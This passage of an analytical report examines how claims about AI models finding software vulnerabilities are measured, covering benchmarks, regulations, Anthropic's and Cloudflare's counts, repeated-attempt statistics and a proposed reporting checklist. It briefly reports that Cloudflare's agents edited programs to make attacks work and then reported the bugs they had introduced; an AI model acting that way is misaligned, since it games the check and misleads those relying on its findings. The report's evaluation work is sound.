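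Outsiders could check these arguments because 1Password released all 6,480 patches and the software that produced and graded them. The terms of Coverity's 2009 licence would have prohibited publishing the comparison. The models' work cost about $16,000, based on 1Password's average cost per attempt. Human grading would have cost far more because, as the paper argues, judging a complicated patch can take as much understanding of the code as writing one.

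PatchBench, a separate test of 213 tasks in C and C++, covers a wider variety of flaws. According to Wheeler, it included precautions against memorised fixes and checks that each patch removed the vulnerability rather than just stopping one example input. The best agent solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent. 1Password's recommendation that experts review AI patches therefore looks sound, but its 26% figure shouldn't be used as a general estimate of how often AI patches work.

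## What must system cards and outside evaluations report, and what do they report?

The main rules for reporting AI evaluations arose from governments' and researchers' worries that models could be dangerous. These rules cover how hard testers should try to get a model's best performance and who should review the results. None of them requires a developer to report how many of its model's vulnerability findings were wrong or how long people spent checking the findings.

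Four documents matter most:

- The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its chapter on the most advanced models is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.
- SB 53, a California law of 2025 on frontier AI models.
- AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.
- STREAM, a checklist for system cards that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

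In the table, elicitation means the work of getting the best performance out of a model, through prompts, tools and computing time.

| | Binding? | Test design | Elicitation | Uncertainty | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | No, but the law behind it is | Valid and reproducible tests | At least as good as likely attackers' | No set statistic | Required, with exceptions |
| SB 53 | Yes | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | No set statistic | Developer discloses its extent |
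| AI 800-2 | No (draft) | Objective first, then benchmark | Included | Intervals or standard errors | Not required |
| STREAM | No | Number of items, scoring, quality control | Model version, safeguards, methods | Uncertainty and number of runs | Can vouch for withheld details |

### The EU and California

Developers of the most advanced models must comply with the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign the Code. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act, so developers have a good reason to sign.

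Signatories give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if they supply an interim report. Cyber offence is one of the four risks they must always consider, and the Code's description of it mentions automated vulnerability discovery. The Code also says testers should have enough computing power and staff, at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and engineers who check the results for software bugs and refusals that make the model seem less capable than it is. Such a check would probably have caught the scoring script that lowered Qwen3.6's score by 86 percentage points. The Code has no equally specific instruction about errors that inflate a model's score, such as CyberGym's credit for triggering the wrong flaw, though its general requirement of internal validity should cover them.

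Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The developer includes any available reports from these evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings. That control is almost the reverse of a DeWitt clause, but it is subject to existing confidentiality obligations, so a developer could still restrict publication through the contract that grants access.

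Most readers will never see a full Model Report, because signatories publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary has to describe the results at a high level, which a developer could do without giving any count of findings.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. But the law lets the company choose the tests, and a company could comply by disclosing that no outside evaluators took part.

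### What the voluntary guides add

NIST released a draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to the trade news site Executive Gov, the draft asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. It was apparently still a draft in July, when *Best Practice* (2026) cited it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published that guide for outside evaluators.

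The network's guide advises evaluators to check an automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample. 1Password learned from such a check that its graders agreed with people only 65.9% of the time. The guide also says that evaluators who adjust their prompts or grading rules along the way should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. With such a record, readers could have seen how many points of SonarSource's score of 84 came from dropping test cases.

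The guide addresses false positives only in an example about hiring software, where a company might prefer high recall to avoid missing good candidates or high precision to filter out unqualified ones. It also leaves out agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, even though a serious search for vulnerabilities is nearly always agentic. It refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for guidance on agentic evaluations.

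NIST's AI 800-3 addresses a problem with many confidence intervals in AI evaluations. A model's score on a fixed set of questions is a different quantity from its performance on similar questions, which is much more uncertain. 1Password's 6,080 patches, for example, were all for the same six vulnerabilities. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at each of six flaws, with success rates of 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 45% and 60%, its average is about 27%. For those six flaws, the 95% margin of error is about one percentage point either way. As an estimate for other flaws of the same kind, the average rests on only six observations, so the margin is about 23 points.

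An evaluator can therefore report a narrow interval that is correct but misleading. To address this, NIST proposes a type of statistical model that can account for some questions being harder than others. It tried the method on 22 language models, with three benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. The method should matter even more for vulnerability benchmarks, which often have few flaws and many attempts at each.

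STREAM is the most detailed of the four on what a system card should contain. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Besides basic facts such as the number of test items, their checklist has some unusual entries:

- which results would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability
- what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether the developer wrote this down in advance
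- how long staff had to interpret the results before release
- any notable disagreements about what the results meant

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks, but think it would be relatively straightforward to extend it to cybersecurity. That seems right for a benchmark like CyberGym, which has a fixed number of tasks and a scoring rule, but less so for a search for new flaws. Such a search has no fixed list of tasks, and its result depends on how people merge duplicates and decide what counts after the model has finished. The checklist has no item on false positives or triage, because a multiple-choice test about viruses doesn't need one.

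One of its ideas would suit vulnerability claims very well. When a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer gives it to an independent body, which confirms in the system card that it has seen the evidence. Developers can't publish the details of unpatched flaws, so readers currently have to take many of these findings on trust.

STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test could get full marks if the developer described it well. But undescribed changes to a test are still a problem. For its o3 model report, OpenAI turned a public multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders can't follow them without good documentation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed and colleagues, 2025) applies the STREAM checklist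 to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, and the comparison doesn't cover their cyber tests.

### What government testers publish

The US government tests models through a small centre at NIST. The centre was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking in August why the centre's reports on certain AI systems were no longer public.

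The halt may not have applied equally to all models. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes pages on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, all from Chinese companies. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so the centre must have published its page on that model after Congress began asking questions, or at most a few days before. If the centre still publishes results for Chinese models but not for American ones, buyers can't use its tests to compare the two. SATE's anonymous results caused a similar problem, though NIST treated all the toolmakers alike.

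The White House has also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House didn't disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using the framework. Test questions should be kept secret so that developers can't train on them, but this reason doesn't apply to the metrics. Without the metrics, a reader who learns that a model "passed" can't tell whether the testers measured recall on known flaws, working attacks or something else.

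On 24 November the centre released further draft guidance on measuring uplift (how much a model improves people's performance at a task) and asked for comments by 22 February 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

### More than 500 high-severity flaws

In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, and described three as examples. In *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, the security consultancy SRLabs recounts what happened next.

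On 20 February, Joe Malcolm wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list, that none of the three examples appeared to have a CVE number and that the fixes for two of them didn't appear to be in any release. Malcolm suggested that the maintainers might not consider the flaws significant, and asked whether the same was true of the other findings.

This was a good question, but the missing CVE numbers were weak evidence against the claim. Less than three weeks had passed since the announcement, and many projects release new versions less often than that. Maintainers also sometimes fix real vulnerabilities without requesting a CVE number. Even if Anthropic had picked the three examples at random, finding no CVE numbers among them would be compatible with up to 56% of the 500 findings having one. Anthropic presumably picked them because they were interesting, which makes them even less useful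 as a sample.

Eli Schwartz replied by pointing to a proposed change to OpenSC, the smart-card software. The change would replace calls to `strcat`, a C function that joins two strings without checking whether the result fits. According to the explanation for the change, `strcat` attracts attention from static analysis tools and people looking for CVEs. Schwartz took this to mean that the change was meant to reduce automated reports, and that the maintainers didn't necessarily think it would make the software safer.

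If Schwartz is right, a merged fix doesn't prove that a finding was a vulnerability. Google's engineers would still have counted the finding as a success, because the developer acted on it. But the reason for the fix matters when the claim is about 500 high-severity flaws.

Anthropic validated the 500 findings with human help, so they belong at the "confirmed" stage, and the developer was at least partly its own assessor. Nobody can calculate precision from the total alone, because that also requires the number of candidates the model produced. The severity ratings are also uncertain. When outside firms later reviewed findings that Claude had rated high or critical in Anthropic's larger programme, they downgraded 31% of those they considered real. At the same rate, about 345 of the 500 would keep their ratings. This is only a rough guide, because the model was different and the people who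 validated the February findings may already have corrected some ratings.

SRLabs argues for measuring whether maintainers accept a report, merge a fix and release it, and whether users then install it, instead of counting findings. SRLabs sells code audits by human experts, so it benefits from scepticism about automated ones. Its list is still a good description of how a finding makes people safer, but it is a poor measure of the model, because a model can't make a volunteer release a new version. Anthropic later published a dashboard with separate counts for each stage, which covers much of what Malcolm asked.

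### Cloudflare's counts

Cloudflare, which provides network and security services for websites, has published counts for each stage of a search for vulnerabilities in its own code. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system in which some agents map a program, others attack it, and a separate agent tries to disprove each finding. A second system, running on a different model, then removes duplicates and judges whether an attacker could reach each remaining flaw in Cloudflare's live services.

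| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 20,799 |
| Survived the first validation | about 12,057 |
| After adding findings from another harness | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Set aside as low-risk or in the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Left for engineers to act on | 7,245 |

The duplicates are 39% of the pooled findings, compared with the 4.4% that VulnCheck counted in Anthropic's programme. A higher share is expected because Cloudflare scans the same code repeatedly and merges findings that a single fix would resolve. Still, a thorough search for duplicates can greatly reduce the total.

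Cloudflare says this process reduces the candidates by roughly 65%, based on comparing 7,245 with 20,799. But the 7,245 includes findings from the other harness, which supplied at least 1,784 of the pooled findings. If all of those survived, the reduction for Cloudflare's own candidates would be about 74%. Cloudflare also describes one pass over a 30,000-line repository in which 100 findings become 80 distinct bugs. A reader could therefore conclude that either a third or four-fifths of the system's findings hold up, depending on which example they use.

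None of these figures is a precision as earlier sections use the term, because models did most of the judging. Cloudflare reports that the share of findings rejected at the first validation fell from 40% to 11%, and credits the better background information its agents now receive. A more lenient validator would produce the same fall. To tell which explanation is right, engineers would need to check a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected findings.

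Cloudflare requires every confirmed finding to come with a test that demonstrates the flaw on the original code, which is a reason to trust its results more than those of a model that checks its own work. It added this rule because agents would edit the program to make their attack work, then report the bug they had just created. Cloudflare treats any finding without a working demonstration as fake, which removes many invalid findings and presumably some real flaws too.

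Cloudflare doesn't claim a false-negative rate, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in its code. Instead it checks whether repeated scans find new bugs, and they still do. A single run of the first, simpler version of its scanner found about half of the bugs that several runs found together.

The table below sets these counts beside three results from Anthropic's models:

| Search | Code | Main assessor | Result | Precision |
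|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Open-source software | Anthropic, with human validation | More than 500 validated | Unknown from the total |
| Mythos on curl, May | 178,000 lines of one program | curl's security team | 1 of 5 accepted | 20% (4% to 62%) |
| Cloudflare, June | 145 of its own repositories | A second model | 7,245 left for engineers | No human-judged rate |
| Anthropic's programme, November | Many open-source projects | Six outside firms | 6,009 confirmed | 94.2% of those reviewed |

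Assessors closer to the software are stricter, and the only row with a maintainer's verdict has by far the smallest sample. The benchmark scores in system cards, such as those for ExploitGym and Firefox 147 in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, don't make up for the shortage of maintainers' verdicts.

### Is it the model or the harness?

In the Aisle test, small models recognised much of what Mythos had found when shown the relevant code. This suggests that the ability to understand such flaws is fairly common, and that a good part of Mythos's success came from the harness around the model.

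The obvious objection is that Aisle had already done the hardest part by choosing which code to examine. Mythos had to search whole programs, while the small models only had to examine the code they were given. The base-rate problem applies here too. A small model that recognises the flaw but also flags 5% of safe functions would appear accurate if tested only on the vulnerable function. In a program of 10,000 functions, it would also raise about 500 false alarms. Whoever selects the code also gives the model a hint by deciding which surrounding functions to include.

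I think the objection is correct but not decisive, because a harness can direct the model to the code. It could split the program into functions, show each one to a cheap model and try to crash the program wherever the model reports a flaw. Whether this works depends on how often the model wrongly flags the other 9,999 functions and how much work it takes to dismiss each false alarm. A repeat of Aisle's test would be much more informative if it included those functions, or at least the patched versions of the flawed ones.

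Cloudflare's experience suggests that both the harness and the model matter. It treats models as interchangeable, and says the biggest improvement in quality came from a harness change that gave its agents a sealed-off environment in which to crash programs. Connecting the static analysis tool Semgrep made no difference, because the agents didn't use it once in a month. But Cloudflare also found, without giving figures, that different models find different shares of the bugs in the same code, which wouldn't happen if the results depended only on the harness.

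Cloudflare, which tested Mythos on 50 of its repositories, was also more impressed by the model itself. CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop* reports that Cloudflare's chief security officer, Grant Bourzikas, said older models could spot many of the same bugs but often couldn't work out how to exploit them. Mythos was better at combining several flaws into one attack and at writing code to prove the attack worked.

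These accounts are consistent if models differ less in noticing flaws than in proving them. Aisle tested whether models notice flaws. A harness like Cloudflare's discards every finding without a working demonstration, so a model that notices a flaw but can't prove it gets no credit. The harness's rules therefore affect how much the choice of model matters. Similarly, in the project-scale study described earlier, a newer model greatly improved the precision of IRIS but not of RepoAudit, whose fixed rules left less for the model to do.

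To divide the credit, a tester needs at least four runs on the same code with the same budget. Here is a made-up example, with the number of confirmed flaws from each:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 60 |
| New model | 40 | 200 |

The new model doubles the result in the old harness and more than triples it in the new one. The new harness triples the old model's result and multiplies the new model's by five. A developer who changes both at once sees only a tenfold improvement and may well attribute it to the model. There's no single correct way to divide the improvement between them, but anyone with the results for all four combinations can see what they would gain by buying the model without the harness. Mozilla found 271 Firefox vulnerabilities with Mythos and fewer than a tenth as many with Opus 4.6, which gives only two of the four results.

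The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators grade every model the same way, but allows them to vary the prompts and settings when measuring each model's best performance. Under this guidance, each developer could bring its own harness to a test of vulnerability finding.

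## Do the same measures apply when the question is how dangerous a model is?

Precision and checking effort describe how useful a tool is to a defender, who has to investigate every false alarm and wants to find every flaw. An attacker may need only one flaw, and can sometimes discard false alarms automatically. A tool that produces too many false alarms for a defender could therefore still be dangerous. This is the best argument against judging risk with measures borrowed from static analysis.

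In the Wireshark test in SATE VI, Tool F found one of the 49 real vulnerabilities. That is a poor result for a team trying to secure the program, but one vulnerability might be all an attacker needs. Of the eight tools that found anything, seven found at least one real vulnerability.

False alarms also cost much less if a script can test them. In Contrast's example, each confirmed vulnerability would cost about $3,609 if 1% of the findings were real and an engineer checked them all. If a script tested each finding for ten cents instead, the cost would be about $19, with $10 for the tests and $9 for the scan.

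Memory errors come close to this ideal. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a memory checker called AddressSanitizer to separate real bugs from false ones. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. Defenders can run the same check, so it doesn't favour attackers. But defenders still have to fix every bug it confirms, while an attacker can stop at the first useful one.

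### Success over repeated attempts

If a model has probability *p* of finding a particular flaw on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At *p* = 0.08 and *k* = 20, this is 81%, even though the model fails on 92% of individual attempts.

OpenAI's o3 had this 8% success rate in an experiment that the security researcher Sean Heelan describes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025). He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code from the Linux kernel's file-sharing server, which contained a flaw he had already found by hand. Over 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, reported no bug 66 times and raised 28 false alarms. (These add up to 102, so there may be a small counting error.) Its precision was about 22%, far below what Coverity's customers would accept. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100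 runs.

Heelan had made the task easier by choosing the code and naming the type of flaw to look for. When given about 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. At that rate, 20 runs would have an 18% chance of finding it at least once. But the reports from those 100 runs also described a similar flaw that Heelan hadn't known about, now listed as CVE-2025-37899.

The formula applies to one target at a time. Using the average *p* across targets always overstates the share found, unless every target is equally hard. Suppose half the targets have *p* = 0.16 and the other half have *p* = 0. The average is still 0.08, but 20 attempts would find 97% of the first half and none of the second, or 48% overall.

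Newer tests show how large this error can be. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Mastermind*, gave two models eight attempts at each of 200 CyberGym tasks, with 15 minutes per attempt. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, had GPT-5.1 Codex Max reproduce 100 Linux kernel flaws from their patches. *MobileCybench* (2026) gave five agents two attempts at each task on mobile apps. The "predicted" column puts the average success rate into the formula:

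| Test | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 8 | 88% | 63.0% |
| CyberGym, GPT-5.4 mini | 22.0% | 8 | 86% | 42.5% |
| Linux kernel flaws | 54% | 2 | 79% | 63% |
| MobileCybench | 25% | 2 | 43% | 31% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini look almost equally capable on one attempt but are 20 points apart after eight attempts, a gap nobody could have predicted from the single-attempt averages. In the kernel test, Pu and colleagues reran the failed cases until they got no new successes, and the total rose only from 63 to 64. The other 36 flaws were probably out of reach for that model and harness.

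Attackers don't have to make independent attempts, though. When Du and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a summary of its earlier failures before each new attempt, it solved 77.0% of the tasks within eight attempts. Attackers can also combine models. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and harness twice each on a real program whose flaws weren't public. The combinations found 265 vulnerabilities in total, but the best single combination found only 60.4% of them. A test of one model may therefore understate what someone with access to several could find.

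The opposite measure is the chance that every attempt succeeds. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, reports both. In one setting, a Gemini model succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 76% of tasks, but there was no task on which all eight attempts succeeded. An Opus model succeeded at least once on 68% of tasks and all eight times on 24%. Gemini is therefore better than Opus if one success is enough, but worse if the model has to work every time.

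Attackers sometimes need reliability too. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, note that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit. But only the finished exploit has to be reliable, and the model can fail many times while building it. Testers should measure the exploit's reliability separately from the model's.

### Flaws that a script can't confirm

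In a comment under the post about o3, Heelan wrote that it doesn't matter if a model produces 99% nonsense, as long as there is a way to verify the results. Many flaws are hard to verify. If a program lets a stranger log in as administrator, for example, nothing crashes. Carlini and colleagues say they lose their near-perfect check for logic flaws like this. Somebody then has to read the reports, so low precision wastes an attacker's time as well as a defender's. Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise in the larger o3 test at about 1 to 50.

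This is a good reply to the objection, but it gets weaker as models improve. Many of the flaws that Galea Curmi and Wilde studied, such as ways around access rules, wouldn't cause a crash. Each model reviewed its own findings and dropped those it considered false. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 34.5% of the remaining security findings were false or unconfirmed. At the lower figure, an attacker would waste little time on bad reports. The self-review also discarded about 10% of the real flaws, including ordinary bugs, but that matters less to an attacker, who needs only one.

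Even a perfect crash check doesn't establish that a flaw is useful to an attacker. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, tried to confirm 2,125 findings from 14 software projects, mostly by running the code:

| Evidence | Findings |
|---|---|
| Crash or other sign of the flaw at runtime | 644 |
| Working demonstration | 224 |
| Confirmed exploitable | 62 |

Wu and colleagues count another 808 findings as not yet tested rather than as harmless, which is the right way to treat them in a risk assessment.

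Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, ExploitBench, also separates triggering a flaw from exploiting it. All the models could trigger the 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. But in the standard harness, only Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process, and it did so for 21 of the flaws. A test that only checked for crashes would not have shown this difference.

The rule for matching results to flaws should also change when we're measuring how dangerous a model is. On the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times through the intended flaw and 226 times through any flaw, intended or not. The lower count better measures whether a model can exploit a specified flaw, but the higher count is a better measure of danger because an attacker doesn't care which flaw worked.

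### How much does a failed search prove?

A model's failure to find flaws is weak evidence that it is safe if the testers made little effort. A model with an 8% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt would miss it in all of ten independent attempts 43% of the time. If all ten attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is about 26%. If 100 attempts all fail, the limit falls to about 3%.

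Each attempt also needs a large enough budget. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, and the security company Irregular studied this on their private cyber tasks. They measured budgets partly in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a risk threshold.

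AISI's samples were too small to estimate exact success rates, but an attempt with the larger limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average. Testing many tasks several times each would cost far more, but a developer claiming that a model is below a dangerous threshold should be willing to pay for it.

Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded, so that nobody can quote only the cost of a cheap successful run. Mythos Preview's most serious OpenBSD finding came from a run that cost under $50, but Anthropic had paid just under $20,000 for a thousand runs. In the kernel test by Pu and colleagues, successful runs cost $2.49 on average, but the cost per success was about $7.20. If the cost per success is still falling at the largest budget in a test, the testers probably stopped too early.

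More attempts don't help if the harness never shows the model the right code. Wu and colleagues scanned an old version of the image library Pillow ten times with the same settings. Each scan reported 125 to 147 findings, but only 56 of the 243 different findings appeared in every scan. That version also contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later. Earlier stages of the harness never passed 16 of these to the model. The model found four of the other five at least once. The 16 misses therefore don't show what the model could do in a better harness.

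A negative result also applies only to the version tested. In 3 of 10 attempts, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack from AISI that no earlier model had completed.

### Capability and observed harm

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted how many AI-found flaws attackers were known to have used. Garrity combined VulnCheck's list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a wider list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, then compared both with VulnCheck's record of known exploitation. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI assistance, 14 (1.3%) were known to have been exploited. Anthropic's Project Glasswing accounted for 126 published CVEs, of which one was known to have been exploited.

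Garrity compares the 1.3% with a rate of about 1.4% for all vulnerabilities, and concludes that AI-found flaws aren't inherently more likely to be exploited. The two rates aren't quite comparable. The 1.4% is the number of vulnerabilities added to the exploitation record in those six months, divided by the number of CVEs published in that time. Many of the exploited vulnerabilities were older, whereas most of the AI-found flaws were probably recent, so attackers had had less time to exploit them. The median delay between publication and known exploitation was 80 days. Comparing flaws of the same age might show that attackers exploit the AI-found ones more often.

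The count is useful evidence that the surge in AI-found flaws hadn't caused a similar surge in known attacks by mid-2026. It doesn't support Garrity's further suggestion that the capabilities of frontier models have been overhyped. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and reported flaws to maintainers before publishing them. A very capable model could cause almost no observed harm under those conditions. The count also leaves out most of what attackers find with AI, because criminals don't seek credit in CVE records.

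### Which figures does each claim need?

For claims about capability, the most useful thing a tester can publish is the number of attempts and successes on each target. Readers can then calculate the average, the share of targets solved at least once and the share solved every time. Claims about usefulness and harm need other data:

| Claim | Figures needed |
|---|---|
| The model is useful to defenders | Precision, recall on known flaws, and checking time per finding |
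| The model could help attackers | Attempts and successes per target, cost per success, and the share of findings with a working exploit |
| The model falls below a danger threshold | The same figures at several budgets, the highest success rate compatible with each zero, and the targets that the harness never showed the model |
| AI-found flaws are causing harm | The share with known exploitation after a fixed time, compared with other flaws of the same age and type |

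## What should a report of AI vulnerability finding contain?

Medical researchers faced a similar problem with diagnostic tests. To measure how accurate a new scan is, they compare its results with those of a slower, more reliable method. The measured accuracy depends on which patients they choose and how good the other method is. In 2003 a group of researchers and journal editors published a checklist for such studies, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD). *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists the 30 items in the current version.

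Much of the STARD checklist also applies to AI vulnerability finding. The scan corresponds to the model, and the more reliable method, which STARD calls the reference standard, corresponds to ground truth or the assessor's verdict. Security research would benefit from such a list. Evertz and colleagues looked for nine common pitfalls in 72 papers on language models and found at least one in every paper. The papers explicitly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained.

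### Thirteen items

Some of these items come from STARD or the AI reporting rules described earlier, and others address failures that none of those standards covers.

1. State the kind of claim, what counts as one finding, and the rule for merging duplicates. Anthropic uses "disclosed" for findings it has reported privately to maintainers, though many readers would take the word to mean published. Identifiers are a poor unit too. On Anthropic's dashboard, three GitHub advisories for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP all cover the same group of findings, so counting advisories would count each of those findings three times. The CVE Program's unit, a flaw that developers can fix independently, is probably the best available. NIST's draft AI 800-2 asks evaluators to start from an objective, but no standard asks for a rule on duplicates.

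2. List every target, including those where the model found nothing. Forty flaws from 50 projects and 40 flaws from 5,000 projects are very different results. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by May, and by November it had reported findings to 680. The rest may have no flaws that the model could find, or may have findings still waiting for review. This item comes from STARD, which asks how researchers found their patients and whether they took them consecutively, at random or by convenience.

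3. Describe the ground truth, the rule for matching a report to a known flaw, and any audit of the labels. In SATE VI, Tool F found either one bug or 12, depending on the matching rule. STARD asks for the reference standard in enough detail to repeat it, and for its cut-offs, with those set in advance kept apart from those chosen later. A reader could then have seen that SonarSource dropped 372 test cases after looking at its results. The label audit comes from STREAM, the checklist for system cards, which asks about quality control.

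4. Give the date on which each known flaw became public and the date on which the model's training data ends. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. Reading a model's output catches only open borrowing of this kind. The researchers behind *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), the comparison of 11 detectors described earlier, inspected the models' sessions and found no explicit reliance on CVE records, but they couldn't rule out that the models had seen the flaws in training. STARD has a close equivalent: it asks whether the person reading the scan already knew the right diagnosis.

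5. Name the exact model version, the harness, any human help, the number of attempts and the total cost. One model name can cover several internal versions, so Evertz and colleagues recommend giving the snapshot or the date of access. Carlini and colleagues give a good short description of a harness. The model ranked each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, separate agents each worked on one file in a sealed-off environment, and a final agent filtered out minor findings. Almost all the flaws needed no human help after the first prompt. STREAM and the EU Code cover most of this item, but neither asks for the total cost of a search.

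6. Publish dated counts for every stage from candidate to patch. The model here is STARD's flow diagram, which tracks how many patients remain at each step of a study. The dates are an addition, and they have to be the right ones. Garrity found that Anthropic had updated its ledger in two large batches, so the "public reveal date" of a finding wasn't the day on which readers could first see it.

7. Measure precision on a random sample, with an interval and a named assessor, and count ordinary bugs, known flaws and flaws that maintainers won't fix separately. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* complained that Anthropic had shown "a highlight reel" and that nobody outside knew the false-alarm rate of Mythos's unfiltered output. Anthropic's later figure of 94.2% doesn't supply it, because the firms checked the most severe-looking findings first. STARD asks for the interval, the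 handling of undecided cases, and whether the assessor had already seen the test result. It also asks what else was wrong with the patients who didn't have the disease. For curl, that would be the 36 ordinary bugs among 45 claimed vulnerabilities.

8. Give recall on known flaws, or state that recall is unknown. Without such a statement, a reader who sees a high precision may assume that the model found most of what was there. STARD asks for sensitivity, which is the medical name for recall. It doesn't ask for an admission that nobody can measure it, because medical researchers usually can.

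9. Report the hours spent on triage, including those spent on false reports, and who paid for them. No standard requires this. STARD's nearest item is harm caused by the test itself, and a volunteer's lost week is arguably the same kind of thing.

10. Show severity ratings from each assessor side by side. The Anthropic dashboard does this for 1,868 findings, and Claude's rating matched the outside firm's for 88.0% of them. But the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings, or 56%. They lowered 169 ratings overall and raised 56. STARD asks how severe the patients' disease was, but not for ratings from more than one assessor.

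11. Run an older model or a conventional tool on the same targets with the same budget. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source software. Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs, and the two older models of none. That comparison is fair in attempts but not necessarily in cost, since a newer model may charge more per attempt. Bossuyt and colleagues mention that the gain from adding one test to another can be more informative than accuracy alone, but STARD doesn't require the comparison.

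12. Disclose funding, access terms and the right to publish. STARD covers funding and the funder's role. The rest follows from the DeWitt clauses in software licences, which kept bad results private. A reader should know whether the developer could delay, edit or block the evaluator's report.

13. Keep a public record of corrections. Anthropic already does this fairly well. An advisory number that it published by mistake stays on the page, struck through. None of the standards discussed here has this item, though STARD's request for a registered plan also lets readers see what changed.

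The 88.0% in item 10 probably overstates how often Claude and the firms agree, because it covers only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic had reported or planned to report. The firms kept a high or critical rating for 96% of the ledger findings that Claude had rated high or critical. In May, they had done so for 69% of Claude's high or critical findings that they judged real. Anthropic reports severe findings first, so many of the downgraded ones may not be in the ledger yet.

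### A minimum for system cards

A developer can't fill in all 13 items on launch day. Maintainers will have answered few of the reports by then, and their severity ratings and working hours don't exist yet. A system card should at least give:

- the model version, harness, human help, and attempts and budget per target
- every target searched, with the result for each (or a total, where naming targets would help attackers)
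- for a benchmark, recall with its matching rule, the false-positive rate on safe code, and a separate score for flaws published after the training data ends
- for new flaws, the number of distinct findings at each stage, with a date
- precision on a random sample of at least 100 findings, with the interval and the assessor, or the words "not measured"
- who paid the assessor, and whether the assessor may publish

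For a search of real software, this takes about 100 words. Here is an invented example:

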